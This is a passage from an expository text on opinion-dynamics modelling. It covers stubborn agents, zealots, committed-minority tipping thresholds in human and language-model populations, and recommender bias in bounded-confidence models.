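In larger populations, the average susceptibility may matter more than how it is distributed. According to *Probabilistic analysis of agent-based opinion formation models*, a population in which half the agents are completely stubborn and half completely open ends up with much the same spread of opinions as one in which everybody is partly stubborn. This would be convenient, because an average is easier to estimate than a value for each person. But the average is not enough to predict the outcome in very small groups. If one of the two agents above is completely stubborn and the other completely open, the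 average is still 0.5, but they agree. The network also has some effect. In *Graphical analysis of agent-based opinion formation models*, opinions moved less on scale-free networks than on the other kinds tested.

A partially stubborn agent is also easy to confuse with one that changes its opinion slowly. Suppose an agent starts at 0 and keeps hearing an opinion of 1. A DeGroot agent that gives 90 per cent of its weight to its own current opinion moves to 0.1, then to 0.19, and passes 0.9 after 22 rounds. A Friedkin-Johnsen agent with a susceptibility of 0.1, listening only to that source, moves to 0.1 and stays there. Both agents hold the same opinion after one message, so an experiment with a single exposure cannot distinguish them. In the Groningen experiments, a second round of influence from the same partner had a smaller effect than the first, which hints at partial stubbornness, but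 separating the two rules would take a longer series of messages.

### Check what the symbol means

Papers use $\lambda$ for opposite things. In *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020), it is susceptibility, as it is here. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (Xing, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for stubbornness, so its $\lambda$ of 0.9 is a susceptibility of 0.1. For the two agents above, mixing up the conventions would turn a final gap of 0.05 into one of 0.82.

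A parameter's name can be as misleading as its symbol. Hunter and Zaman's "stubbornness factor" is higher for agents who are more open to persuasion. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) mistakenly states that setting every susceptibility to 0 gives the DeGroot model, while its own formula requires them all to be 1. The quickest check is to set the parameter to 0 in the update rule and see whether the agent ignores other agents' opinions.

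### Zealots in the voter model

When opinions can only be yes or no, agents cannot compromise on an intermediate value such as 2/3. In the voter model, an agent who never changes opinion is called a zealot. If there are zealots on both sides, the number of yes agents keeps fluctuating indefinitely.

In a population of ten agents who can all meet, one is a zealot for yes, one is a zealot for no, and the other eight copy whomever the program picks for them. If three of the eight currently hold yes, the number rises to four when the program picks one of the five persuadable no agents (probability 5/10) and then one of the four yes agents, including the zealot (4/9), for a combined probability of 20/90. The number falls from four to three when the program picks one of the four persuadable yes agents (4/10) and then one of the five no agents (5/9), which is also 20/90. Because these probabilities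 are equal, the population spends as much time at three as at four in the long run. The same holds for every neighbouring pair of numbers, so all nine possibilities, from zero to eight, are equally likely, and a nine-to-one majority for yes is as common as an even split.

The same balancing works for any number of zealots. With $Z_A$ zealots for view A, $Z_B$ for view B and $S$ persuadable agents, let $P(n)$ be the long-run probability that $n$ persuadable agents hold A. Moves up from $n$ must balance moves down from $n+1$:

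$$P(n)\,(S-n)(n+Z_A) = P(n+1)\,(n+1)(S-n-1+Z_B)$$

In a large population, this fixes how fast the probability changes with the share $x = n/S$. The slope of its logarithm is $(Z_A-1)/x - (Z_B-1)/(1-x)$, and adding up the slopes gives

$$p(x) \propto x^{Z_A-1}(1-x)^{Z_B-1}$$

This is a Beta distribution with mean $Z_A/(Z_A+Z_B)$, which does not depend on the size of the public. On average, the public therefore splits in the same proportion as the zealots.

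| Zealots for A | Zealots for B | Average share holding A | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 29 points |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 11 points |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 5 points |
| 120 | 60 | 67% | 3.5 points |

*On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) analyses this model and simulates it with 1,000 voters. With equal numbers of zealots on each side, the distribution soon becomes a bell curve whose width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of zealots. A few dozen zealots on each side can therefore keep a population of any size close to an even split. If all the zealots are on one side, a finite population eventually joins them, but this doesn't establish how large the committed minority must be to win quickly.

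Mobilia and colleagues also found bell curves on a ring and on a square lattice, so the result is not limited to fully mixed populations. Position has some influence when there are few zealots. With one zealot for each view placed at random on a ring, an even split is about 1.4 times as likely as in a fully mixed population.

A larger public does not change the width, but it takes longer to move away from its starting opinions. In Mobilia and colleagues' equations, an initial imbalance shrinks to about a third of its size in $N/(Z_A+Z_B)$ rounds, where $N$ is the total population. With 50 zealots on each side, that is 10 rounds for 1,000 agents and 10,000 rounds for a million. A simulation that is scaled up but not run for longer will therefore mostly show the starting opinions.

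Mobilia and colleagues compared their simulated swings with American presidential elections from 1876 to 2004. In the elections without a strong third candidate, the winner's share ranged from 47.8 to 61.05 per cent. The resemblance is only qualitative. The model produces swings of a few points only with dozens or hundreds of zealots, whereas a country has millions of loyal partisans. With a million zealots on each side, the standard deviation would be 0.035 percentage points, and almost every election would be a near-tie. Random changes average out in the model because each agent copies somebody independently of the others. Real voters react together to recessions, scandals and candidates, so a modeller who wants realistic swings has to add such shared events.

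### Two opposed media outlets

In the averaging and voter models, equally strong opposed sources keep a population around the middle, but they may not when people choose which source to consult. *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence* (Zheng and Porter, 2026) adds two stubborn outlets to the Deffuant model, at $M$ and $-M$ on an opinion scale from −1 to 1. At each step the program picks an agent, which consults an outlet with probability 0.1 and moves halfway towards it, however far away it is. Otherwise the agent meets another agent, and they compromise if their opinions are within the confidence bound.

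Agents choose an outlet without a recommender and prefer the one on their own side. An agent with opinion $x$ picks the positive outlet with probability $1/(1+e^{-5x})$, which is 50 per cent at $x = 0$, 73 per cent at $x = 0.2$ and 92 per cent at $x = 0.5$.

The agents split into two camps when the confidence bound is small and form a single main cluster when it is large. For outlets at ±0.5, this change happens at a bound of about 0.5, a quarter of the scale. The single cluster stays in the middle if the outlets are moderate, but drifts towards one of the outlets if $M$ is above 0.4.

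To see why, suppose that chance has put the cluster at 0.1. Its members now pick the positive outlet 62 per cent of the time, so the average outlet opinion they hear is $0.245M$. If $M$ is 0.3, this average is 0.07, which is closer to the middle than the cluster is, and the cluster moves back. If $M$ is 0.8, the average is 0.20 and the cluster moves further out, where its members favour the positive outlet even more. It stops where its position equals the average outlet opinion:

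$$x^* = M \tanh\left(\frac{5x^*}{2}\right)$$

For outlets at ±0.5, this gives about 0.36. Zheng and Porter also offer an approximate formula that gives $x^*$ directly. For outlets at the ends of the scale, the formula gives 0.83 where the equation gives 0.99, so it is better to solve the equation numerically.

The threshold of 0.4 holds only for one level of selectivity. It is 2 divided by the 5 in the choice formula, a number Zheng and Porter held constant throughout. If people were less selective, with a 2 in place of the 5, even outlets at the very ends of the scale would cause no drift. Anyone applying the result to a real media system would first have to measure how strongly people's opinions affect their choice of outlet.

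The drift may not be the final stage either. In one run with outlets at ±0.65, the cluster came to rest after about 3 million steps. After about 10 million, a second large cluster appeared on the opposite side, dividing the public again, and it was still growing when the run ended at 50 million. If the run had ended before the second cluster appeared, one outlet would have seemed to have won over the public.

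Noorazar describes two bounded-confidence studies, one of them with a single media outlet, in which a stubborn source sometimes attracted fewer agents when it broadcast more often. This is likely because the source quickly pulls in the agents nearest to it, who then lose contact with others they might have brought along.

### Stubbornness in experiments

The Friedkin-Johnsen model has more laboratory support than most opinion models. In *Assessing the Model*, Friedkin and Johnsen (2011) tested it on discussion groups of two, three and four people. They first checked whether the range of outcomes, from full agreement to none, fitted the model's general implications. They then compared its predictions with the attitudes people reported before and after the discussion. The 2017 *Tutorial* describes the model as validated for small and medium-sized groups. The 2016 paper on stubborn agents cites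 the same line of research for the view that groups usually fail to agree because their members are stubborn, and seldom because they have had too little contact.

The laboratory evidence is good support for a model of a committee but weaker support for a model of a country, partly because of the starting view. In a laboratory, this is the view a person reported before the discussion, but in a simulation of public opinion it is the view the agent held when the program began, which corresponds to no moment in society. The *Tutorial* notes that the fixed view can instead be separate from the starting opinion, for example as the product of media influence. This is often the better choice for a national model, but the modeller then has to estimate the fixed views as well as the susceptibilities.

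In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) tested how zealots affect a group of real people. They recruited 2,520 participants online for a four-minute voting game with two parties of 12 players. Each player saw a running poll of a few others and could change their vote at any time. If a party won more than 60 per cent of the final vote, its members received 2 units of money and their opponents 0.5. If neither party did, nobody received anything. Players therefore wanted their own side to win but preferred losing to deadlock.

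In some games, bots that always voted for their own party took the place of human players. Stewart and colleagues estimated how people respond to polls from games without bots, and used those estimates to predict the games with them:

| Game | Average vote share, predicted | Observed | Games with a winner, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no bots | 50% | 48% | 63% | 55% |
| bots placed to favour one party | 56% | 53% | 19% | 18% |
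| bots placed evenly for both parties | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0% |

The predictions for the games with bots were close, and they are a test because the estimates did not use those games. Six well-placed bots among 24 players gained their party about three points of the vote, but the party did not win significantly more often than its opponent. The bots' larger effect was to block agreement, as zealots on opposing sides do in the voter model.

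The human players did not behave like voter-model agents, who copy anyone they meet. MIT News' *How “information gerrymandering” influences voters* reports that players nearly always voted for their own party when the poll showed it winning or showed a deadlock, but about half switched when the other party looked set to win. Some players behaved like zealots throughout. But players were randomly assigned to parties called purple and yellow, so their stubbornness was about a payoff. The experiment shows that a few people who never yield can deadlock a group, but it doesn't estimate how many voters would refuse to yield on a question they care about.

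### Inferring stubbornness from a few answers

Outside the laboratory, a modeller may have only a record of each person's yes-or-no answers on a few occasions. Such records fit many levels of stubbornness. For example, a person might start with a view of 0.9, listen only to a source at 0, and answer yes whenever their opinion is at least 0.5. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen model, they settle at $0.9(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is their susceptibility. They therefore keep answering yes at any susceptibility from 0 to 0.44, and asking them again would not narrow that range.

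Xing and colleagues studied the problem for whole groups. They simulated ten agents, each with one of four levels of stubbornness, and kept only the yes-or-no answers. Of the roughly one million possible combinations of stubbornness, a solver found several that would have produced exactly the same answers, even though the researchers had told it who influenced whom. In practice, a modeller would usually have to estimate those links too.

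The method is more useful for ruling out combinations, because the modeller can reject a whole range if no combination in it can reproduce the answers. A modeller who can design the survey should ask for opinions on a fine scale, since most of the information about susceptibility is in small shifts, which do not show up in yes-or-no answers.

### A fixed trait or a changing one

The Friedkin-Johnsen model gives each agent one susceptibility and keeps it constant. This is reasonable for a single discussion of one issue. Across several issues, it implies that the same people are hard to persuade about everything, which is a strong claim about personality. *Learning hidden influences* mentions another interpretation, in which an agent's attachment to its starting view is the lasting effect of past outside influences. Under that interpretation, a farmer might be immovable on water rights but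 easily persuaded about school uniforms.

The voting game also suggests that resistance depends on the situation. Stewart and colleagues note that players who prefer deadlock to the other party winning should act as zealots whatever the polls show. The same person could therefore be persuadable in one game and a zealot in another that differs only in its payoffs. Resistance may also depend on how confident a person is in a particular answer. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* describes an experiment in which 59 people answered 15 general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and could revise it after seeing another person's answer and confidence. With repeated measurements like these, a modeller can check whether the same people resist every time or whether resistance varies with their confidence in each answer. Without such data, it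 is safer to draw a new susceptibility for each agent on each issue, and to check whether the results change when agents keep the same one.

Stubbornness can also grow with time. Hunter and Zaman cite political research finding that people's ideology and party loyalty are very open to change in early adulthood and much less so later. Agents in their model therefore give less and less weight to new posts. If the weights shrink slowly enough, this doesn't affect where average opinions settle, which depends only on the network and the completely stubborn agents.

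"Slowly enough" means that the weights must add up to infinity. Suppose an agent hears the same message again and again. If it gives the messages weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, its opinion gets as close to the message's position as we like. If the weights are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, its opinion never moves more than halfway there, however many messages follow. An agent whose weights shrink this quickly never fully gives up its early views, so the order in which it hears the two sides permanently affects its opinion.

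## Finding how large a committed minority must be

In the voter model, a committed minority eventually wins, however small it is, unless it faces committed opponents. Doubling its size halves the time it needs, but there is no minimum size for success. In other models, a minority just below a threshold size converts almost nobody, while one just above it soon converts everyone. Published thresholds include 10 per cent for a well-known simulation, 25 per cent for groups of people playing an online game, and from 2 to 67 per cent for populations of language models. A modeller needs to know how one of these figures was produced before using it.

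### The naming game

The naming game is a model of how a population settles on a shared name for something without anyone directing it. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, used a version with two names, A and B. Each agent has one or both names in memory, and every step has three parts:

1. The program picks a speaker and a listener at random.
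2. The speaker says a name from its memory, choosing at random if it knows both.
3. If the listener already knows that name, both agents forget the other one. If not, the listener adds it to memory.

When an agent that knows only B hears A, it then knows both, and it keeps only whichever one it hears next. While A is rare, that will usually be B, so the agent usually goes back to knowing only B. This gives the majority an advantage that it doesn't have in the voter model, where a single conversation converts an agent in either direction.

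Committed agents know only A and never change. Let $p$ be their share of a large, fully mixed population, and let $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{AB}$ be the shares of persuadable agents who know only A, only B, or both. Xie and colleagues' equations are

$$\frac{dn_A}{dt} = -n_An_B + n_{AB}^2 + n_{AB}n_A + \tfrac{3}{2}\,p\,n_{AB}$$

$$\frac{dn_B}{dt} = -n_An_B + n_{AB}^2 + n_{AB}n_B - p\,n_B$$

The last term in each equation describes the committed agents' influence. Committed agents turn B-only agents into undecided ones at the rate $p\,n_B$. An undecided agent settles on A every time a committed agent speaks to it and half the time when it speaks to a committed agent, which together give the factor of 3/2. The other terms describe persuadable agents influencing one another.

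The population is at rest when both rates are zero. One solution is complete victory for A. For the others, let $z$ be the share of agents who have B in memory, alone or alongside A. The equations then reduce to

$$p = \frac{2(2z - 1 - z^3)}{1+z}$$

The right-hand side is 0 when $z$ is 1, rises to 0.0979 when $z$ is about 0.81, and falls back to 0 when $z$ is about 0.62. With 5 per cent committed agents there are two solutions. The population settles at the first, $z = 0.94$, where 89 per cent of all agents still know only B. The second, at 0.67, is unstable, and if a shock pushed the population well past it, the population would switch to A. When the committed share exceeds 9.79 per cent, the equation has no solution, so A takes over.

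An observer would get little warning of the change, because just below the threshold 65 per cent of agents still know only B. A slightly larger committed minority reduces that share to zero.

In a finite population, even a minority below the threshold eventually wins, because a long enough series of chance conversations will go its way. Xie and colleagues found that the average time this takes grows exponentially with population size when the minority is below the threshold, but only logarithmically when it is above. The threshold is therefore sharp only in large populations. In a simulation with 100 agents, a minority of 9 per cent may well win within a run of ordinary length.

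Small changes to the model's rules alter the threshold. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) found that it falls to about 7 per cent when only the listener updates its memory. Andrea Baronchelli's primer *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports thresholds between 10 and 40 per cent when agents differ in how committed they are. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), a single committed agent, 0.3 per cent of the population, overturned the convention in a simulation on a real social network of 327 people. Agents in that simulation talked in groups and did not always accept the group's agreement.

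### An experiment with ten groups

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested for a threshold with real people. They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired group members at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face, the same one throughout. Both people typed a name for it. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Participants then saw what their partner had typed. They did not know how large the group was, and they were not paid for agreement across the whole group.

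Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers' confederates then began typing a different one, such as "Mary", and kept doing so until the end. The researchers ran the groups in five pairs of equal size. In each pair, the committed minority made up less than 25 per cent of one group and at least 25 per cent of the other.

The five smaller minorities, of up to 21 per cent, all failed. In their groups, an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name by the final round. Among the five larger minorities, which all succeeded, those of 25 to 27 per cent won over between 72 and 100 per cent of the others, and one of 31 per cent won over everyone. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

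Ten groups are enough to show that the size of the minority matters. If size had no effect, the chance that the five groups that changed would be the five with the largest minorities is 1 in 252. But the results don't establish that the threshold is 25 per cent, because no group had a minority between 21 and 25 per cent and the threshold could lie anywhere in that gap. Each size also had very few trials, and five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 per cent. Centola and colleagues' simulations suggest that in groups this small, playing for so short a time, chance decides the outcome when the minority is between about 20 and 30 per cent. They say they do not expect 25 per cent to be universal.

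The result is more convincing because the team predicted it. Their model, like the naming game, has speakers and listeners, but each agent remembers the last $M$ names it heard and says the most common one. The *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) explain that the team used an earlier experiment on the same website to estimate that $M$ was at least 12. A memory of 12 implies a threshold of 24.2 per cent.

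### Why memory raises the threshold

Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, worked out how the threshold in this model depends on memory. Let $r$ be the share of all spoken names that are A, and $\Phi(r)$ the probability that a persuadable agent says A when that is the share it hears. With a committed share $C$, the population is at rest when

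$$r = C + (1-C)\,\Phi(r)$$

An agent that remembers three names says A if at least two of them were A, so $\Phi(r) = 3r^2 - 2r^3$. If A makes up 20 per cent of what it hears, it says A only about 10 per cent of the time. Agents therefore say the minority's name less often than they hear it, and the committed agents have to make up the difference, which grows with the length of the agents' memory.

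| Names remembered | How often an agent says A if it hears A 20% of the time | Committed share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 20% | any |
| 3 or 4 | 10% | 11% |
| 5 or 6 | 6% | 17% |
| 11 or 12 | 1% | 24% |
| 25 | less than 0.1% | 31% |

As memory grows without limit, the threshold approaches 50 per cent. An agent that remembers only one name is a voter-model agent. It says each name exactly as often as it hears it, so there is no threshold for zealots in that model.

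Most of the gap between 10 and 25 per cent comes from how much an agent must hear before it changes its mind. Naming-game agents switch after two conversations favouring the new name, whereas an agent with a memory of 12 must have heard it in more than half of the last 12. Wyse and Foxall also tried a memory of two in which an undecided agent settles on whichever name it hears next. This is equivalent to the naming game with only the listener updating, and has the same threshold of just over 7 per cent. If the agent instead drops its older memory first, the threshold disappears, even though the agent still remembers two names.

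The threshold depends heavily on memory length, but participants' choices alone set a lower limit on that length and no clear upper one. The model predicted about 80 per cent of the choices with any memory longer than ten. Much of that accuracy was easy to achieve, because most people in a settled group type the same name every time. The outcomes narrow the range further, because a memory of 25 would put the threshold at 31 per cent, above the minorities of 25 to 27 per cent that succeeded.

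Population size and the number of neighbours have smaller effects on the threshold. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, it stayed at 24.2 per cent for populations from 1,000 to 100,000. It dropped slightly, but stayed above 20 per cent, when each agent had only ten neighbours. Preferences can matter more. When agents valued the new name twice as much as the old one, a committed minority of less than 10 per cent was enough.

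The size of the minority needed also depends on how long the simulation runs, so a threshold is hard to interpret without a stated time limit. After 20 rounds in those simulations, even a committed half of the population had not converted everyone. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, let committed agents move around a network and found that, in many settings, even small minorities always won if the run was long enough, so they measured how long the takeover took instead.

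### Predicting tipping from costs and benefits

Centola's participants had no reason to prefer one name to another. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups that would gain from a change but could be stuck with an old habit. Their 1,020 students formed 54 societies, most with 20 members. In every period, each student met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but then their preferences switched to green one by one. If partners chose different colours, both paid a penalty, and each one's penalty rose with the number of people in the society choosing the other colour, so the first people to choose green paid the most.

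The researchers calculated a tipping threshold from the benefit $b$ of choosing the preferred colour and the maximum penalty $p$:

$$f = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{b}{p}$$

The threshold $f$ is the share of people who must already have switched before switching is worthwhile for someone who expects not to influence others. If the benefit is 14 per cent of the penalty, $f$ is 43 per cent, and if it is 40 per cent of the penalty, $f$ is 30 per cent. Some people will switch first in the hope that others follow, so a society can reach the threshold without planted agents. The model predicted that this would happen if $f$ was below about 35 per cent, and only rarely above that.

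| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| larger benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| reward for early switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
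| faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows, which is the 96 per cent success rate the paper reports. The researchers estimated two of its parameters from the experiment, but it did well even on conditions they had left out of the estimation. According to Andreoni and colleagues, it also correctly predicts all ten of Centola's groups.

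The formula fits the last five rows less well. The benefit and the penalty were the same as in the baseline, where no society changed, yet 16 of these 30 societies did. In one condition early switchers could also earn an extra reward, but 13 of the 24 societies without it changed too. The model can explain this if a poll makes people more confident that others will follow, but the researchers inferred the size of that effect from the results. So the benefit and the penalty predict tipping well when expectations stay the same, but a modeller who wants to predict the effect of a poll or a publicity campaign has to measure expectations separately.

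The 35 per cent figure is the share of people who must switch before others find it worthwhile to do so. It does not directly measure how many committed agents a campaign needs. Most of the people who switched first in the experiment would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. They tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity, which the researchers measured separately.

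### Populations of language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated the naming experiment with language models in place of people. Each agent received a prompt with the rules, its score and the results of its last few rounds, then chose between two letters, such as Q and M. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Most populations had 24 agents, all running on the same model. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Much more capable models have been released since.

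The committed share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent with Llama 2. Much of this variation depends on which letter was the convention. In each population, one letter was more likely to become the convention, and replacing it took a larger committed minority than replacing the other. With Llama 3.1, a population that had settled on the less likely letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

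Testing a single agent would not have revealed this preference, because a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose the two letters about equally often. The difference appeared by the third round. An agent that had played M and then Q, and met the opposite letter both times, next chose M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Over many rounds, such differences led the whole population to settle on M.

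In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how large a committed minority must be to switch a population from one convention to another, testing many pairs of conventions with Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4, Llama-3.2-3B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. For one pair of emotion words, a committed 3 per cent of DeepSeek agents could switch the population from one word to the other, but switching it back took more than 63 per cent. A committed group can sometimes exploit this asymmetry by promoting a third word first, which in some cases made possible a change that no direct campaign could achieve. However, fewer than one in ten of the two-step routes took less total effort than the direct one.

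All these populations were fully mixed. In October 2026, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 10,000 agents on networks and varied where the committed ones sat. Running a language model for every conversation would have cost too much. The agents instead followed recorded probabilities, which an earlier study had obtained by presenting every possible memory to Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. These models, too, have newer successors. The table gives the median committed share needed to overturn a convention:

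| Network | Committed agents at the hubs | Placed at random | At the least connected agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| a few agents have very many links | 3% | 16% | 35% |
| most agents have similar numbers of links | 6% | 13% | 15% |

The order was the same in every condition, so a modeller who assumes random placement may greatly underestimate the influence of a minority that controls the most connected accounts. Results varied widely around the medians. In 15 cases the old convention collapsed by itself, and in 27 it survived unless at least 95 per cent of agents opposed it. Network structure had a less consistent effect. Populations of GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents were easier to tip on sparse networks than when fully mixed, but Llama populations were harder to tip on sparse networks when the committed agents opposed the preferred word.

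Whether or not language models can stand in for people, it is worth testing a change in both directions when modelling human opinion, because two alternatives that look equivalent can have very different thresholds. Centola's ten groups could not reveal such a difference because the researchers did not swap the roles of the old and new names.

### Can a threshold apply to political opinion?

The threshold experiments all concern choices that are worth more when others make them too. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, give the example of a crowded pavement, where it hardly matters whether people keep left or right as long as they all do the same. Political opinions are seldom like this. A person who disagrees with a stranger about taxes loses nothing comparable to the 10 cents in Centola's game, and may gain approval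 from friends for standing firm. Without a reward for matching other people, there is no reason to expect someone to adopt a new view after hearing it often enough.

The choice must also carry little moral weight. Xie and colleagues intended their model for situations in which people lose little by changing their opinion, and Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional attachment could make people more resistant. In the simulations by Centola and colleagues, agents who valued the old convention twice as much as the new one still switched when the committed minority was somewhat larger. All of those agents would switch under enough pressure, but someone who thinks abortion is murder, or a fundamental right, might never switch and should be modeled as a committed agent.

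That creates a further difficulty, because the experiments had committed agents on one side only. Adding an opposed group to Wyse and Foxall's equation gives

$$r = C_A + (1 - C_A - C_B)\,\Phi(r)$$

With a memory of three, a minority of 15 per cent committed to A is well above the threshold of 11 per cent and converts everyone if unopposed. If another 15 per cent are committed to B, a population that starts with B mostly stays with B, and only 23 per cent of persuadable agents come to say A. If just 5 per cent are committed to B, the threshold for A rises only to about 12 per cent, although those opponents never convert. A modeller therefore needs to know whether the two sides are similar in size, as they often are in politics. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) covers the naming game with committed groups for several opinions at once.

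Xie and colleagues themselves applied their result too broadly. They mention as a historical precedent that the American civil-rights movement began shortly after African Americans came to make up more than 10 per cent of the population. But that share includes all African Americans, not just committed activists, and the movement faced opponents who were just as committed to segregation.

Thresholds fit better where political behaviour resembles a convention, such as which word people use for a group of immigrants or whether colleagues display party badges at work. Even then, the model describes what people do in public, not what they believe. Centola's participants typed "Mary" because it earned them money, and they did not have to believe it was the woman's name.

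## Adding a biased recommender

In most of the models so far, chance or a fixed network determines which agents meet. On a platform, a recommender does much of this matching. A modeller can have the recommender pick an agent's next partner, add links to the network, or select and order the posts that an agent sees. The choice matters because a biased pick of partner affects one meeting, while a biased link keeps exposing an agent to the same agent's opinions until somebody cuts it.

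In these models, algorithmic bias means that the recommender is more likely to pair agents who already hold similar opinions, not that it favours one side of the issue.

### Picking the next partner

Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, added this bias to the Deffuant model. The program picks agent $i$ at random, as before, but then picks partner $j$ with probability

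$$p_i(j) = \frac{d_{ij}^{-\gamma}}{\sum_{k \neq i} d_{ik}^{-\gamma}}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two opinions and $\gamma$ is the strength of the bias. If the distance is within the confidence bound, both agents move to the midpoint. If $\gamma$ is 0, every partner is equally likely and the model is the ordinary Deffuant model.

Suppose an agent has only two possible partners, at distances of 0.1 and 0.4. The program is $4^\gamma$ times as likely to choose the nearer one, so it chooses that partner 50 per cent of the time when $\gamma$ is 0, 80 per cent when it is 1 and 90 per cent when it is 1.6.

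The formula divides by zero when two agents hold the same opinion, so Sîrbu and colleagues treat every distance below 0.0001 as 0.0001. This minimum has a large effect on who meets whom. With a $\gamma$ of 1.6, an agent is about 370,000 times as likely to meet a given partner with an identical opinion as one at a distance of 0.3. With a minimum of 0.01, the ratio would be about 230. A reimplementation should use the same minimum or report the difference.

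The main simulations had 500 agents with evenly spread starting opinions and 100 runs per setting. (A preprint, Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, gives 85 runs, with the same main results.) To keep tiny clusters from inflating the count, the researchers weighted clusters by size:

$$C = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of agents in cluster $i$. Two clusters of 250 agents count as 2, while clusters of 400 and 100 count as 1.47.

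With a confidence bound of 0.32, the unbiased model ended in one cluster. The average number of clusters began to rise before $\gamma$ reached 1 and was close to 2 at a $\gamma$ of 1.6. With a bound of 0.35, extra clusters appeared from a $\gamma$ of about 1.3, and with a bound of 0.2, the average rose from two towards three. Above 0.4, the agents always ended in one cluster. Near the transition, some runs end in one cluster and others in two, so an average between 1 and 2 may not describe any individual run.

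The bias splits the population because agents with similar opinions merge before they meet anyone who could connect them to the rest. For example, suppose four agents hold opinions of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, and the bound is 0.32. If the two close pairs meet first, they settle at 0.25 and 0.65, too far apart to influence each other again. If the agents at 0.3 and 0.6 meet first, both move to 0.45, within reach of the two outer agents, and all four can still agree. When the program picks the agent at 0.3, it chooses the one at 0.6 as its partner a third of the time without bias, but only 13 per cent of the time when $\gamma$ is 1.6.

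Even when the agents eventually agree, bias makes them take much longer. With a bound of 0.4, the time to consensus grew roughly in proportion to $\exp(\gamma^{3.4})$. The guide curve that Sîrbu and colleagues drew through their results gives 35 meetings per member of the population without bias, 95 when $\gamma$ is 1 and about 4,900 when it is 1.6. A meeting between agents with similar opinions removes little disagreement, because the total distance between opinions falls in proportion to the gap the meeting closes.

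Sîrbu and colleagues conclude that consensus would in practice never appear under a strong bias. That depends on how often agents meet. Every meeting involves two agents, so if the average agent has ten meetings a day, consensus would take a week without bias and about two years and eight months when $\gamma$ is 1.6. That is too long for an election campaign, but not for a slow change in attitudes to marriage.

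A split was also more likely in smaller populations and in those that started with a gap in the middle of the opinion scale. Sîrbu and colleagues acknowledge that random noise could change their results, and in Mäs and Flache's test of bounded confidence, a little noise merged the camps.

### Media outlets in a biased environment

Pansanella, Sîrbu and colleagues (2023), in *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments*, added media outlets to this model as completely stubborn agents. After each meeting between two agents, an agent also interacts with an outlet with a fixed probability. The agent moves halfway towards the outlet, but only if the outlet is within the confidence bound. In Zheng and Porter's model, by contrast, an outlet could attract an agent from any distance.

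The team compared four media landscapes, with outlets placed on a scale from 0 to 1: one moderate outlet at 0.5, one extremist outlet at 0, two opposed outlets at 0.05 and 0.95, and those two together with a moderate one. They used 100 agents and 100 runs per setting. Small populations split more easily, so the exact bounds at which these populations divide shouldn't be applied to larger ones.

Without algorithmic bias, more frequent broadcasts from the moderate outlet produced more clusters, although the researchers had expected the outlet to prevent polarisation. With a bound of 0.3, for example, an outlet at 0.5 can't influence an agent at 0.1, but a neighbour at 0.3 could draw that agent towards the middle. After two broadcasts, the neighbour has moved to 0.45 and is too far away to influence the agent, which stays behind. With a biased recommender, occasional broadcasts reduced the number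 of clusters, but frequent ones increased it again.

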